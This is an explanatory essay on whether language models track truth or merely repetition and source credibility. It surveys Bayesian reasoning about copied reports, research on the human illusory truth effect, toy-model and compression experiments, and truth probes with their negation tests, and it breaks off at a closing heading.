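# Do Language Models Track Truth, or Repetition and Source Credibility?

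## What it means to track truth, and when repetition and sources are good evidence

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge collection of text and then writes text of its own, usually in answer to a question. Many people now use these models to look things up. The text a model learns from contains a great deal of truth and a fair amount of falsehood, mostly with nothing to mark which is which. But true claims tend to appear more often than false ones, and in more reputable places. A model could therefore get most questions right either by picking up on what is true or by picking up on what people say often and what trusted sources say. Both methods would give the same answers to everyday questions, but different answers when somebody repeats a falsehood many times or presents it as the work of a respectable institution.

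Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a large text collection. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can study these directly, using a simple classifier called a probe, instead of relying on what the model writes. With retrieval, software fetches documents when a user asks a question, often from a web search, and adds them to the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Repetition and sources can therefore matter both in the text a model learned from and in the documents in its prompt.

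Tracking truth means changing one's answer when the facts change, even if repetition, source and style stay the same. A credibility cue is a feature of text that often accompanies true claims but does not make them true, such as repetition, a named institution or technical style.

The idea of tracking comes from the theory of knowledge. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that to know something, a person must have a true belief that they would not hold if it were false and would hold if it were true. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* applies the requirement to the reasons for the belief instead, which must be ones that would not exist if the belief were false. By that standard, the fact that forty websites report a claim is a good reason to believe it if they would not have published it had it been false, and no reason otherwise.

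A model has access to most facts only through text, and no reader, human or machine, could respond to a change in the facts that left all the text the same. The definition holds repetition, source and style fixed but lets other evidence vary. For example, a claim may contradict something better established, fail a calculation, or trace back to a single interested party. A system that tracks truth has to respond to such evidence.

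Relying on other people's word is not in itself an error. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, pointed out that nearly everyone takes even the roundness of the earth on the word of others, and that you cannot know your own birthday without being told. Most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, and argue mainly about how and when it works. They disagree, for example, about whether testimony is a basic source of justification or reduces to perception, memory and inference. A model fresh from pretraining has very little except testimony to go on, so it would be odd to fault it for using some. It is fairer to ask whether the model discounts a cue once that cue stops being informative.

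### A worked example

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20 percent, meaning that before hearing any reports you would give it one chance in five. Each source reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after *n* independent reports = prior odds × (0.8 / 0.2)ⁿ

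The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and each report multiplies them by 4. One report brings them to 1, which is a probability of 50 percent. A second independent report brings the probability to 80 percent, and a third to about 94 percent.

Now suppose that two of the three sources reprinted the other one. Once the original report exists, the reprints appear whether the claim is true or false. Their probability is 1 either way, so the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The evidence supports only 50 percent, but a reader who counts the three reports as independent arrives at 94. Counting ten copies as independent would push the same claim above 99.99 percent, and ten copies take almost no effort to make.

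In practice, copying is often more selective than this, because an editor may check a story before reprinting it. If an outlet reprints 90 percent of the true reports it sees and 60 percent of the false ones, each reprint multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5. Two reprints from outlets that check separately raise the probability from 50 to about 69 percent. How much to discount a repeated report therefore depends on whether and how well the outlets checked it, and ignoring every repeated report would also be wrong.

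The same arithmetic applies to a source's reputation. If a source reports 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, its report by itself raises the probability of the claim from 20 percent to about 83 percent. But if an outlet's owner wants the claim in print, and the outlet would run it just as readily if it were false, its ratio on that topic is 1, even if its record on football results is excellent.

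### The illusory truth effect

People make a comparable mistake, judging a statement truer because they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it for about fifty years. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated across sessions. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, whether true or false, and stayed flat for the rest.

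The illusory truth effect is real but not large. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. It did not differ reliably between true and false statements. It also did not depend on what share of a study's statements were true, so participants did not discount repetition even where most statements were false and repetition was a poor guide to truth, though they often had no way of knowing the share. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. Marking particular statements as false reversed the effect on average, though this comparison does not adjust for other differences between the studies.

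Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what participants knew. They concluded that people tend to judge by fluency, the ease with which they process a familiar sentence, and consult their knowledge only when they can't judge by fluency.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that order of events. In a reanalysis of earlier data, a model of judgment in which knowledge comes first did about as well as one in which fluency comes first. Two new experiments with 324 people then favoured the knowledge-first model. Repetition affected judgments of even wildly implausible falsehoods, but its effect on them was the smallest, at 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. In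 one of the experiments, a helpful hint before some statements made people much more accurate but did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge probably plays a larger role than Fazio's team allowed, but it does not stop fluency from influencing judgment.

People can forget where a claim came from and still find it more believable because they have seen it before. Begg and colleagues in 1992, and Law in 1998, gave participants a source when they first saw a statement but withheld it when they later judged whether the statement was true. Law attributed marketing claims to a source like a consumer report or one like a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, participants who remembered the source trusted the consumer report more. Those who had forgotten it rated the commercial's claims as truer than claims they had never seen. Henkel and Mattson's *Reading is believing* (2011) reports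 a similar pattern, in which repeated statements became more believable whether they came from a reliable or an unreliable source.

Forgetting the source does not fully explain why repetition increases belief. In *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020), participants could see the source while they judged each statement. They believed credible sources more and repeated statements more, and the two effects were additive, so a dubious source lowered a statement's rating but did not cancel the boost from repetition. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that sources can also gain credibility by repeating statements, so the two cues may reinforce each other.

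*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) is the human study closest to the worked example. It gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. Compared with reading one optimistic article, reading four raised confidence by 15 points on a 100-point scale when they cited different experts and by 13 points when they cited the same one. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants could pick out the names they had seen, so inattention does not explain the result.

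Participants may have assumed that four journalists would not all quote the same person unless that person was credible. That would be reasonable, as in the careful-editor case from the worked example. So Yousif and colleagues repeated the study with essays on a Swedish tax proposal by students who clearly had no means of checking anything. The boosts were 12 and 11 points. In another experiment, the illusion persisted even after participants had just said that independent sources deserve more belief.

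People do eventually discount copies, though. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), showed participants up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, citing either different experts or the same expert repeatedly. The two groups were similarly confident after four favourable posts. With further posts, participants' confidence kept rising if the experts differed but levelled off if the expert was the same. A second experiment with posts against the crops gave the same pattern. In the worked example, by contrast, most of the gap between copied and independent reports appears by the third report.

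The research on people is useful as a comparison and a source of experimental designs, but it doesn't predict how a language model will behave. The leading explanation of the effect in people relies on a feeling of ease, which we need not assume a model has.

### Tests that separate truth from its cues

The basic method is to vary truth separately from a cue, such as repetition or source credibility, and see which one the model's answers follow. There are four main ways to do this.

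**False but frequent claims.** Many people repeat the false claim that vitamin C prevents the common cold, so a model that relies on frequency should agree with it. A model that rejects the claim may still be relying on frequency, though, because well-known misconceptions are often corrected, and its training data may contain the correction as often as the myth. Obscure falsehoods that someone has repeated many times and nobody has rebutted make a harder test.

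**True but rare claims.** If a model rejects a fact that appears on only one web page in its training data, it may be because the model treats rare claims as less likely to be true, or only because it never learned this one. Rare true claims should therefore be compared with equally rare false ones. A model that tracks truth should separate the two groups wherever it has other evidence, such as a date that fits or a sum that works out. A source's silence can also be evidence, but it is easy to misread. In the worked example, the probability that a claim is true falls from 20 percent to about 6 when a source that would probably have reported it if true did not. If no source would have covered the matter anyway, the lack of reports is not evidence either way.

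To compare copied with independent reports, the experimenter keeps the number of documents and their content the same and varies only their origins. The design of Yousif and colleagues carries over well to language models, including its single-report baseline. Without that baseline, the experimenter can't tell whether a model that treats copied and independent reports alike is overrating the copies or ignoring corroboration altogether. The experimenter also has to check that the model can identify who copied whom when asked. Researchers have run repetition experiments of this general kind on models, mostly with documents placed in the prompt.

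One test is to give a model an impossible claim in a credible style, such as a polished journal paper from a named institute announcing a machine that puts out more energy than it takes in. If the prior probability of the claim is one in a million, three independent reports of the quality used in the worked example raise it to only about 64 in a million. The model should reject the claim however well the paper is written. The test also needs a matching case with sound content and sloppy writing, because otherwise a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

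## How next-word training can favour true statements

At each position in its pretraining text, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log₂ P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

averaged over the whole text collection. The loss is small when the model gave the actual next token a high probability. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes this standard objective and points out that a model trained on it fits the frequencies in its data, including imbalances in how often different facts appear.

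The formula for the training loss has no term for truth. Suppose 70 percent of the texts containing a certain half-finished sentence complete it one way and 30 percent another. A model with no other information gets the lowest loss by giving the two endings probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, whichever is correct.

Tracking truth can still reduce a model's loss if it helps to predict text that frequency alone does not. True statements may tend to appear near other true statements, so recognising one would help to predict the next. Correct answers may also follow a rule that a model can learn once and apply everywhere, while mistakes come in many unrelated forms. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by training small models on artificial data.

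### True statements near other true statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis that, in ordinary text, true statements appear more often alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Suppose a writer claims that the moon landing was a hoax and continues "and that the Earth is". A model that represents the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability than it otherwise would, and so predict the text better.

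To check the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues used what they describe as news articles, in which each event has a label for whether it happened. They kept 71,274 events with a definite label, from 2,913 articles. About 2.1 percent of the events were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044 percent of the time. The actual figure was 0.090 percent, about twice as high.

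This is weaker support than it seems. The labels come from *MAVEN-FACT*, for which Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. "Certain-false" therefore means that the article says an event did not happen. An accurate report that a storm killed nobody and destroyed no homes would contain two certain-false events and no false claims. The check shows that denials cluster in the same articles, which could be true even if false claims did not cluster. The hypothesis is still plausible, because an author who gets one thing wrong through carelessness or dishonesty will probably get other things wrong too.

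### How much a model gains by inferring truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy data set in which the hypothesis holds by design. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. For example, the subjects might be "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and the attributes "Paris" and "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the program draws both at random from the full list of attributes. A single hidden bit, true or false, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen. Wording and style don't reveal this bit, so a model can infer it only by comparing the first attribute with what it has memorised.

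Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and half of the examples are true. If it ignores the hidden bit, its best prediction for the final attribute puts about half the probability on the correct one and spreads the rest over all the alternatives. On true examples it pays one bit of loss that it could have avoided, because it could have been certain. On false examples it also pays one bit too many, because it has wasted half its probability on the correct attribute. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving from inferring the hidden bit is

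saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is known as the binary entropy of ρ. The saving is largest, at one bit, when half of the examples are true. It falls to 0.72 bits when 80 percent are true, 0.08 bits when 99 percent are true and zero when all of them are. A model trained on nothing but true statements would gain nothing by distinguishing them from false ones, so in this account some falsehood in the training data is what makes truth worth representing.

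### How the toy model separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on data with 512 subjects, in which 99 percent of the examples were true. As training went on, they fitted probes to the model's activations to test whether the probes could tell true examples from false ones.

Training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorised the correct attributes and predicted them more than 99 percent of the time on true examples. It was just as confident on false examples, where the prediction was wrong. A linear separation between true and false statements appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement. A higher proportion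 of true examples delayed this second phase, but it still occurred when 99.9 percent of examples were true. It did not occur when all of them were true, which is what the entropy formula would suggest.

The separation depends on layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a model's activations to a fixed length. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the details in a simplified version of the model whose weights they could read directly. When this model processes "France", it adds a component for the remembered answer, Paris, and subtracts one for France. When it processes "Paris", it adds a component for France and subtracts one for Paris. If the text pairs France with Paris, these four components cancel. If the text pairs France with Rome, the model is left with added components for Paris and Italy and subtracted components for France and Rome.

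These leftovers increase the geometric length of the list of activations, so normalisation shrinks everything in it by a larger factor. Suppose every component has a size of 1 before the model averages over the two tokens. The squared length is then 2 after a match and 3 after a mismatch. Another component that always starts at 1 becomes 1/√2, or 0.71, after a match and 1/√3, or 0.58, after a mismatch. A probe can tell the two cases apart with a threshold. The same shrinking spreads the model's next prediction more evenly across the possible tokens after a mismatch, which reduces the loss on false examples.

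Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, no linear classifier can separate true from false at the first attribute in the simplified model. In the fully trained toy model, probes similarly did no better than chance just before the normalisation step but succeeded just after it.

### "True" here means most frequent

The toy model has no access to the facts. It compares each statement with the attribute that appeared most often for that subject in training, and Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly define "truth" this way in their setup. The mechanism therefore tracks agreement with most of the training text rather than truth. If most training examples had given Lyon as the capital of France, it would have grouped "Paris" with the false statements.

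The correct answer can be the most frequent one even when most examples are false. Suppose only 10 percent of the examples are true and the rest each give an attribute drawn at random from 512. The correct attribute then appears about 10.2 percent of the time and each wrong one about 0.2 percent, because the false examples are spread across so many attributes. If the false examples all gave the same wrong attribute, it would be the most frequent whenever they outnumbered the true ones.

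### Random errors and coherent errors

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) examined this difference by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main data set, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In the random-error condition, the incorrect solution contained an arbitrary mistake, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the coherent-error condition, the incorrect solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

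The experiment was based on the idea that correct mathematics is easy to compress. A model can learn one rule that solves every problem of a given type, but it has to memorise arbitrary errors one by one. A false rule that applies consistently should be about as easy to learn as the true one, so a model should not favour the true rule.

To measure any preference, Krestnikov adds up the probability a model gives to every incorrect solution that the error-generating program could have produced:

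share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible incorrect solution)]

Half of the solutions in training are correct, so a model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores 50 percent. A score reliably above 50 percent means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency would explain.

The largest model in the main experiment had 86 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its share was 59.0 percent with random errors. With coherent errors, the shares for all four model sizes were between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. These are slightly below 50 percent because the coherent false solutions were a little shorter on average, which makes them easier to predict. Results were similar in a separate data set where each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. The table gives the share in percent by number of parameters.

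| Training data | 3.5 million | 12 million | 26 million | 86 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, both solutions to each problem | 18.6 | 31.6 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
| Random errors, one solution to each problem | 50.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.4 |
| Coherent errors, one solution to each problem | 47.3 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 50.1 |

The small models in the first row could score low without favouring falsehood, because a model that has not learned the mathematics cannot put much probability on the correct solution, even if its training data contains no false ones. In a related control, models with 3.5 million parameters trained only on correct solutions scored 64 percent, whereas a perfect model would score 100.

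### Why comparing pairs overstates the effect

Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to one correct and one incorrect answer. Suppose half of the solutions in training are correct and the other half are divided evenly among five errors. A model that reproduces these frequencies assigns 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 10 percent to each error. The correct solution is more probable than any single error, so the model gets a perfect score on the pairwise test even though it only matches the training frequencies and has no preference for truth.

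At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test gave 87.4 percent on random errors. That is 37 points above chance, while the share was 9 points above. The pairwise test doesn't have this flaw with coherent errors, because each problem then has only one false solution.

The difference led Krestnikov to withdraw some earlier claims. One experiment had given models several competing false rules for each type of problem, with the rule for each problem chosen at random. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47 percent with one false rule to 88 percent with ten, which seemed to show that models reject errors more strongly when those errors are harder to compress. But the share for the same models did not rise. It was 47.9 percent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten. The share also did not rise in another experiment, which was designed to vary how much information it takes to describe the errors.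 Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for the work, not as a mechanism the experiments have established.

That second experiment also produced the one exception to the finding about coherent errors. With a single false rule, the correct solution's share was above 50 percent at every model size, ranging from 62.6 percent in the smallest model to 55.6 percent in the largest. Length doesn't explain this result, because the correct and false solutions were almost the same length. The false rule may have been harder to learn than the correct one, which would mean that consistency alone does not make a falsehood as easy to learn as the truth.

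### When false solutions outnumber correct ones

The type of error matters even more when false solutions are in the majority. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. If the models had simply matched these frequencies, the correct solution would have received 50, 33 and 20 percent, but it received 56, 45 and 36 percent. The 36 percent figure falls to 31 among solutions of equal length, still well above 20.

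Coherent errors, which follow a consistent false rule, gave the opposite result. A model with 3.5 million parameters followed the majority of its training solutions. It picked the correct solution in 47 percent of pairs when half of the training solutions were false, 28 percent when 60 percent were false, and 10 percent when 80 percent were false.

Errors can have some of this effect even if they vary. In further experiments with models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, the false answer to a multiplication was off by an amount that depended on a digit the model could work out from the problem. The correct answer's share was about 55 percent with random errors and about 43 percent with this learnable pattern. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the specific false answer that fit the pattern, so the models may have become less confident in the truth without coming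 to prefer the falsehood.

Evidence against a false rule does not necessarily help either. An earlier version of the paper describes adding observations to the training text, such as a count of 50 items next to a false calculation that predicted 40. Models still chose the correct solution only about 49 percent of the time on problems without observations. This is probably because the false rule was always wrong in the same way, so a model could learn the discrepancy as another rule. Pairwise accuracy rose to between 60 and 71 percent when false calculations interacted with checks from other areas of mathematics, though Krestnikov did not measure the share in that experiment.

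So far there is little evidence of the same preference in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered names in Wikipedia paragraphs and trained models on a mix of original and altered versions. When the substitutions were consistent, the models picked the original paragraph 46 to 49 percent of the time. This measure didn't work for random substitutions, which allow thousands of possible false versions. Even models trained only on unaltered paragraphs picked the original 2 to 6 percent of the time, when the figure should have been close to 100 percent.

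These results suggest that next-token training can filter out mistakes that people make independently, because such mistakes tend to differ. It offers much less protection against a falsehood that always takes the same form, such as a popular myth or a false account repeated across a state's media outlets.

### Inferring who is writing

Joshi and colleagues proposed a broader explanation in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024). They suggested that models learn to represent different kinds of author, called personas, some truthful and some not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Because these stay fairly constant, working out who is writing makes the rest of a text easier to predict. For example, a reader who can tell from the first paragraph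 that the writer believes the Earth is flat can better predict the claims in the second.

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis simplifies this account to one author who is always right and another who answers at random, with no difference in style between them. Joshi and colleagues assume that truthful and untruthful authors use different words, which makes the authors easy for a model to tell apart. Ravfogel and colleagues removed such clues from their toy data, and their model still learned to separate true from false.

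A model trained on real text can probably check a statement against memory and also use credibility cues, namely the style of the text and the accuracy of the statements around it. These methods would fail in different circumstances. Memory can expose a false claim about a familiar subject, however well written, but it can't help with a subject absent from the training data, where only the credibility cues remain. An invented claim in sober, encyclopaedic prose, surrounded by accurate facts, should therefore get a higher probability than the same claim on a page full of obvious errors. This means a dishonest author can mislead the model by writing in that style and surrounding the false claim with accurate facts.

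The persona account also explains why a model might produce a falsehood even if it represents the truth internally. To predict what a conspiracy theorist will write next, a model has to give false statements a high probability. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing characters such as Aristotle, who held that the Sun orbits the Earth. Assigning a character through the prompt changed what the models said but had little effect on the results of truth probes applied to their internal states. Ordinary fine-tuning on a character gave a similar result. The probe results did show a large, broad shift in cases of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

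What a model learns about authors seems to survive later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified activation patterns associated with personas early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an openly documented model. Adding these patterns to the activations of the finished model, which had since been trained as an assistant, still changed its behaviour.

### From toy models to large ones

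Ravfogel and colleagues showed with a toy model that a model trained on next-token prediction can learn to separate true from false statements internally without anybody labelling them, provided that the truth of neighbouring statements is correlated. Their experiments cannot establish that large models learn the separation for the same reason or compute it in the same way.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained slightly larger transformers, with two to nine layers, on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false, and saw the same sequence of memorisation followed by separation. They trained on one type of fact at a time, such as where people work, so they did not test whether the separation carries over to other types.

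They also tested Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. It had to complete a sentence about which language somebody speaks. The model assigned the correct answer a probability about four and a half times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. That fits the hypothesis, but a model that had only learned to continue any pattern in its prompt would behave the same way. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements tended to raise the probability of the correct answer again.

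In Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size whose developers released copies from throughout its training, the two phases overlapped. After 3,000 training steps the model could complete only 24 percent of the test facts, but false context already made its predictions less certain. A probe's ability to distinguish true context from false grew gradually over the rest of training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in this model. The signal seemed to build up across many layers, so the explanation from the toy model does not carry over unchanged.

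Real text also differs from the toy data in ways that could make a model more or less likely to favour true statements. Real facts have logical connections that the toy data lacks, so a false claim about a city's location may conflict with claims about its country, climate and neighbours. Learning these connections could also lead a model to favour claims that fit together. But the toy data's falsehoods are drawn at random from a list, whereas people often make the same mistakes, and their false claims are usually plausible enough to resemble true ones.

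*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the outcome can change even late in full-scale pretraining. The researchers tested copies of OLMo-3 saved at many points during its pretraining. In one test, they gave the model correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model could label all the examples correctly by judging either what is true or what sounds true, but the two approaches would give different answers to the test questions.

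During training, the model switched back and forth between following what was true and following what sounded true, while its loss and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable. In an arithmetic test where a misleading pattern competed with the correct answer, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 82 percent after 2.21 trillion. Averaging five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

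Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallower methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training may determine which kind the model uses. Larger models used general methods more often, but showed the same instability on harder tasks.

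## Whether models carry an internal signal for truth

Ravfogel and colleagues showed with their toy model that next-word training can reward a model for separating true statements from false ones internally. To find out whether large models do this, researchers fit probes to their activations. Many of these probes classify simple statements as true or false almost perfectly. Showing that they detect truth is harder, because true statements also tend to be more familiar and more widely accepted, and are sometimes worded differently.

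### How a probe works

A researcher starts with statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." The researcher runs each statement through a model, which processes it in a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of activations for every token. The researcher usually records the list for the last token at one chosen layer, because by that token the model has processed the whole statement.

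The simplest probe compares averages. If μ⁺ is the average list of activations for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

is the truth direction, a line in activation space along which true and false statements separate. To score a new statement, the probe takes its activations x, measured from the overall average, multiplies each by the matching number in θ and adds up the results. It then converts the total, written θ·x, to a number between 0 and 1:

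score = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Suppose a model has only two activations. Two true statements have activations (3, 2) and (1, 0), and two false ones have (−1, 0) and (−3, −2). The averages are (2, 1) for the true statements and (−2, −1) for the false ones, so θ, the difference between them, is (4, 2). A new statement at (1, −1) has a total of 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the probe classifies it as true.

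Suppose the first activation reflects truth and the second reflects how familiar the wording is. The true statements in the training set happened to be more familiar, so the probe gives some weight to familiarity. A false but very familiar statement at (−1, 4) has a total of −4 + 8 = 4 and a score of 0.98. The probe confidently labels it true, even though it classified all four training statements correctly.

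Real models have thousands of activations per token, and nobody knows in advance what each one reflects. Researchers therefore test probes on new statements, ideally with different topics and sentence forms. They often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

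A probe that uses thousands of numbers might find a pattern in almost anything. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On statements about animals, four types of probe then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the trained weights. So pretraining creates the separation between true and false statements. But pretraining also teaches a model which words go together, and this control doesn't show whether the probes detect that or truth.

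### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method that trains a probe without truth labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They took yes-no questions and wrote out each one with both answers. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "no" version is true, and training reduces

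loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues also subtracted the average activations of the "yes" and "no" versions separately, so that the probe could not succeed by detecting the final word.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the probe was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This suggests that activations can contain a correct answer that the model does not give, although the wrong answers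 did not mislead most of the models. Four of the ten data sets asked about the sentiment or topic of a text, so the probe was partly detecting correct classifications rather than facts about the world.

However, a probe can also minimize this loss by tracking any other property that a question either has or lacks. For example, it could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that mention an animal, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms would then be zero, even though the probe had learned nothing about truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), arguing that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, but the next most prominent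 one may not reflect knowledge either.

### Separating truth from likely text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements, using simple, uncontroversial ones. They studied Llama 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They were concerned that a probe might detect whether text is likely rather than true. For statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model assigned to the text.

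Negation reverses that relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for the meanings of Spanish words. A probe that detected only likely text would therefore get most negated statements wrong. Marks and Tegmark also built a comparison set of texts that make no factual claims and end in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token.

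A probe trained on plain and negated statements about cities also worked on negated statements about Spanish words, with 96 percent accuracy on the 13-billion-parameter model and 99 percent on the largest. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared this with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. The classifier scored 50 percent, which is chance, so surface wording doesn't explain the transfer. On two other pairs of data sets, it did much worse than chance because the wording it had learned to associate with true statements was associated with false ones in the new data, and vice versa.

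Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model uses this information. They gave it a prompt asking whether Chicago is in Canada, and replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement pushed the model's answer towards "true". Shifting activations along the truth direction also made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. These interventions show that the signal affects the model's answers, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show. But a model might use familiarity to decide what is true, so the signal could still represent familiarity rather than truth.

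In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false claims that one number is larger than another was opposite to the direction for claims that it is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of claim shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models may represent something like how closely two terms are associated, and that a more general notion of truth develops with scale. Because they chose uncontroversial statements, their results do not show whether the models represent truth or consensus.

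### When a representation counts as a belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were early critics of truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed to detect false statements, and found that the probes failed on sentences containing "not". A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but fails on "Paris is not in France" has probably learned something other than truth.

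Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. It should be accurate about matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a claim and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. And the model should use it to produce its answers.

A representation could meet these standards on everyday facts and still follow the training text wherever most of that text is wrong. Meeting them would therefore be good evidence that a model has something like beliefs, but not that those beliefs track the truth.

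### The dispute over negation

Bao and colleagues argue that the failures on negated sentences come from the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned to follow instructions. However, the researchers counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed while being only slightly better than chance.

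A probe's performance also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe at every layer of several models, concentrating on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. This would happen if the probes detected only whether a city and a country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on plain statements began to work on negated ones.

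Researchers who probed only an early layer of this model would conclude that it has no coherent representation of truth, but they would conclude the opposite from a middle layer. Levinstein and Herrmann were therefore right to distrust probes that had not passed a negation test, but a probe's failure at one layer does not show that the model lacks a better signal elsewhere.

### Recalled facts and computed answers

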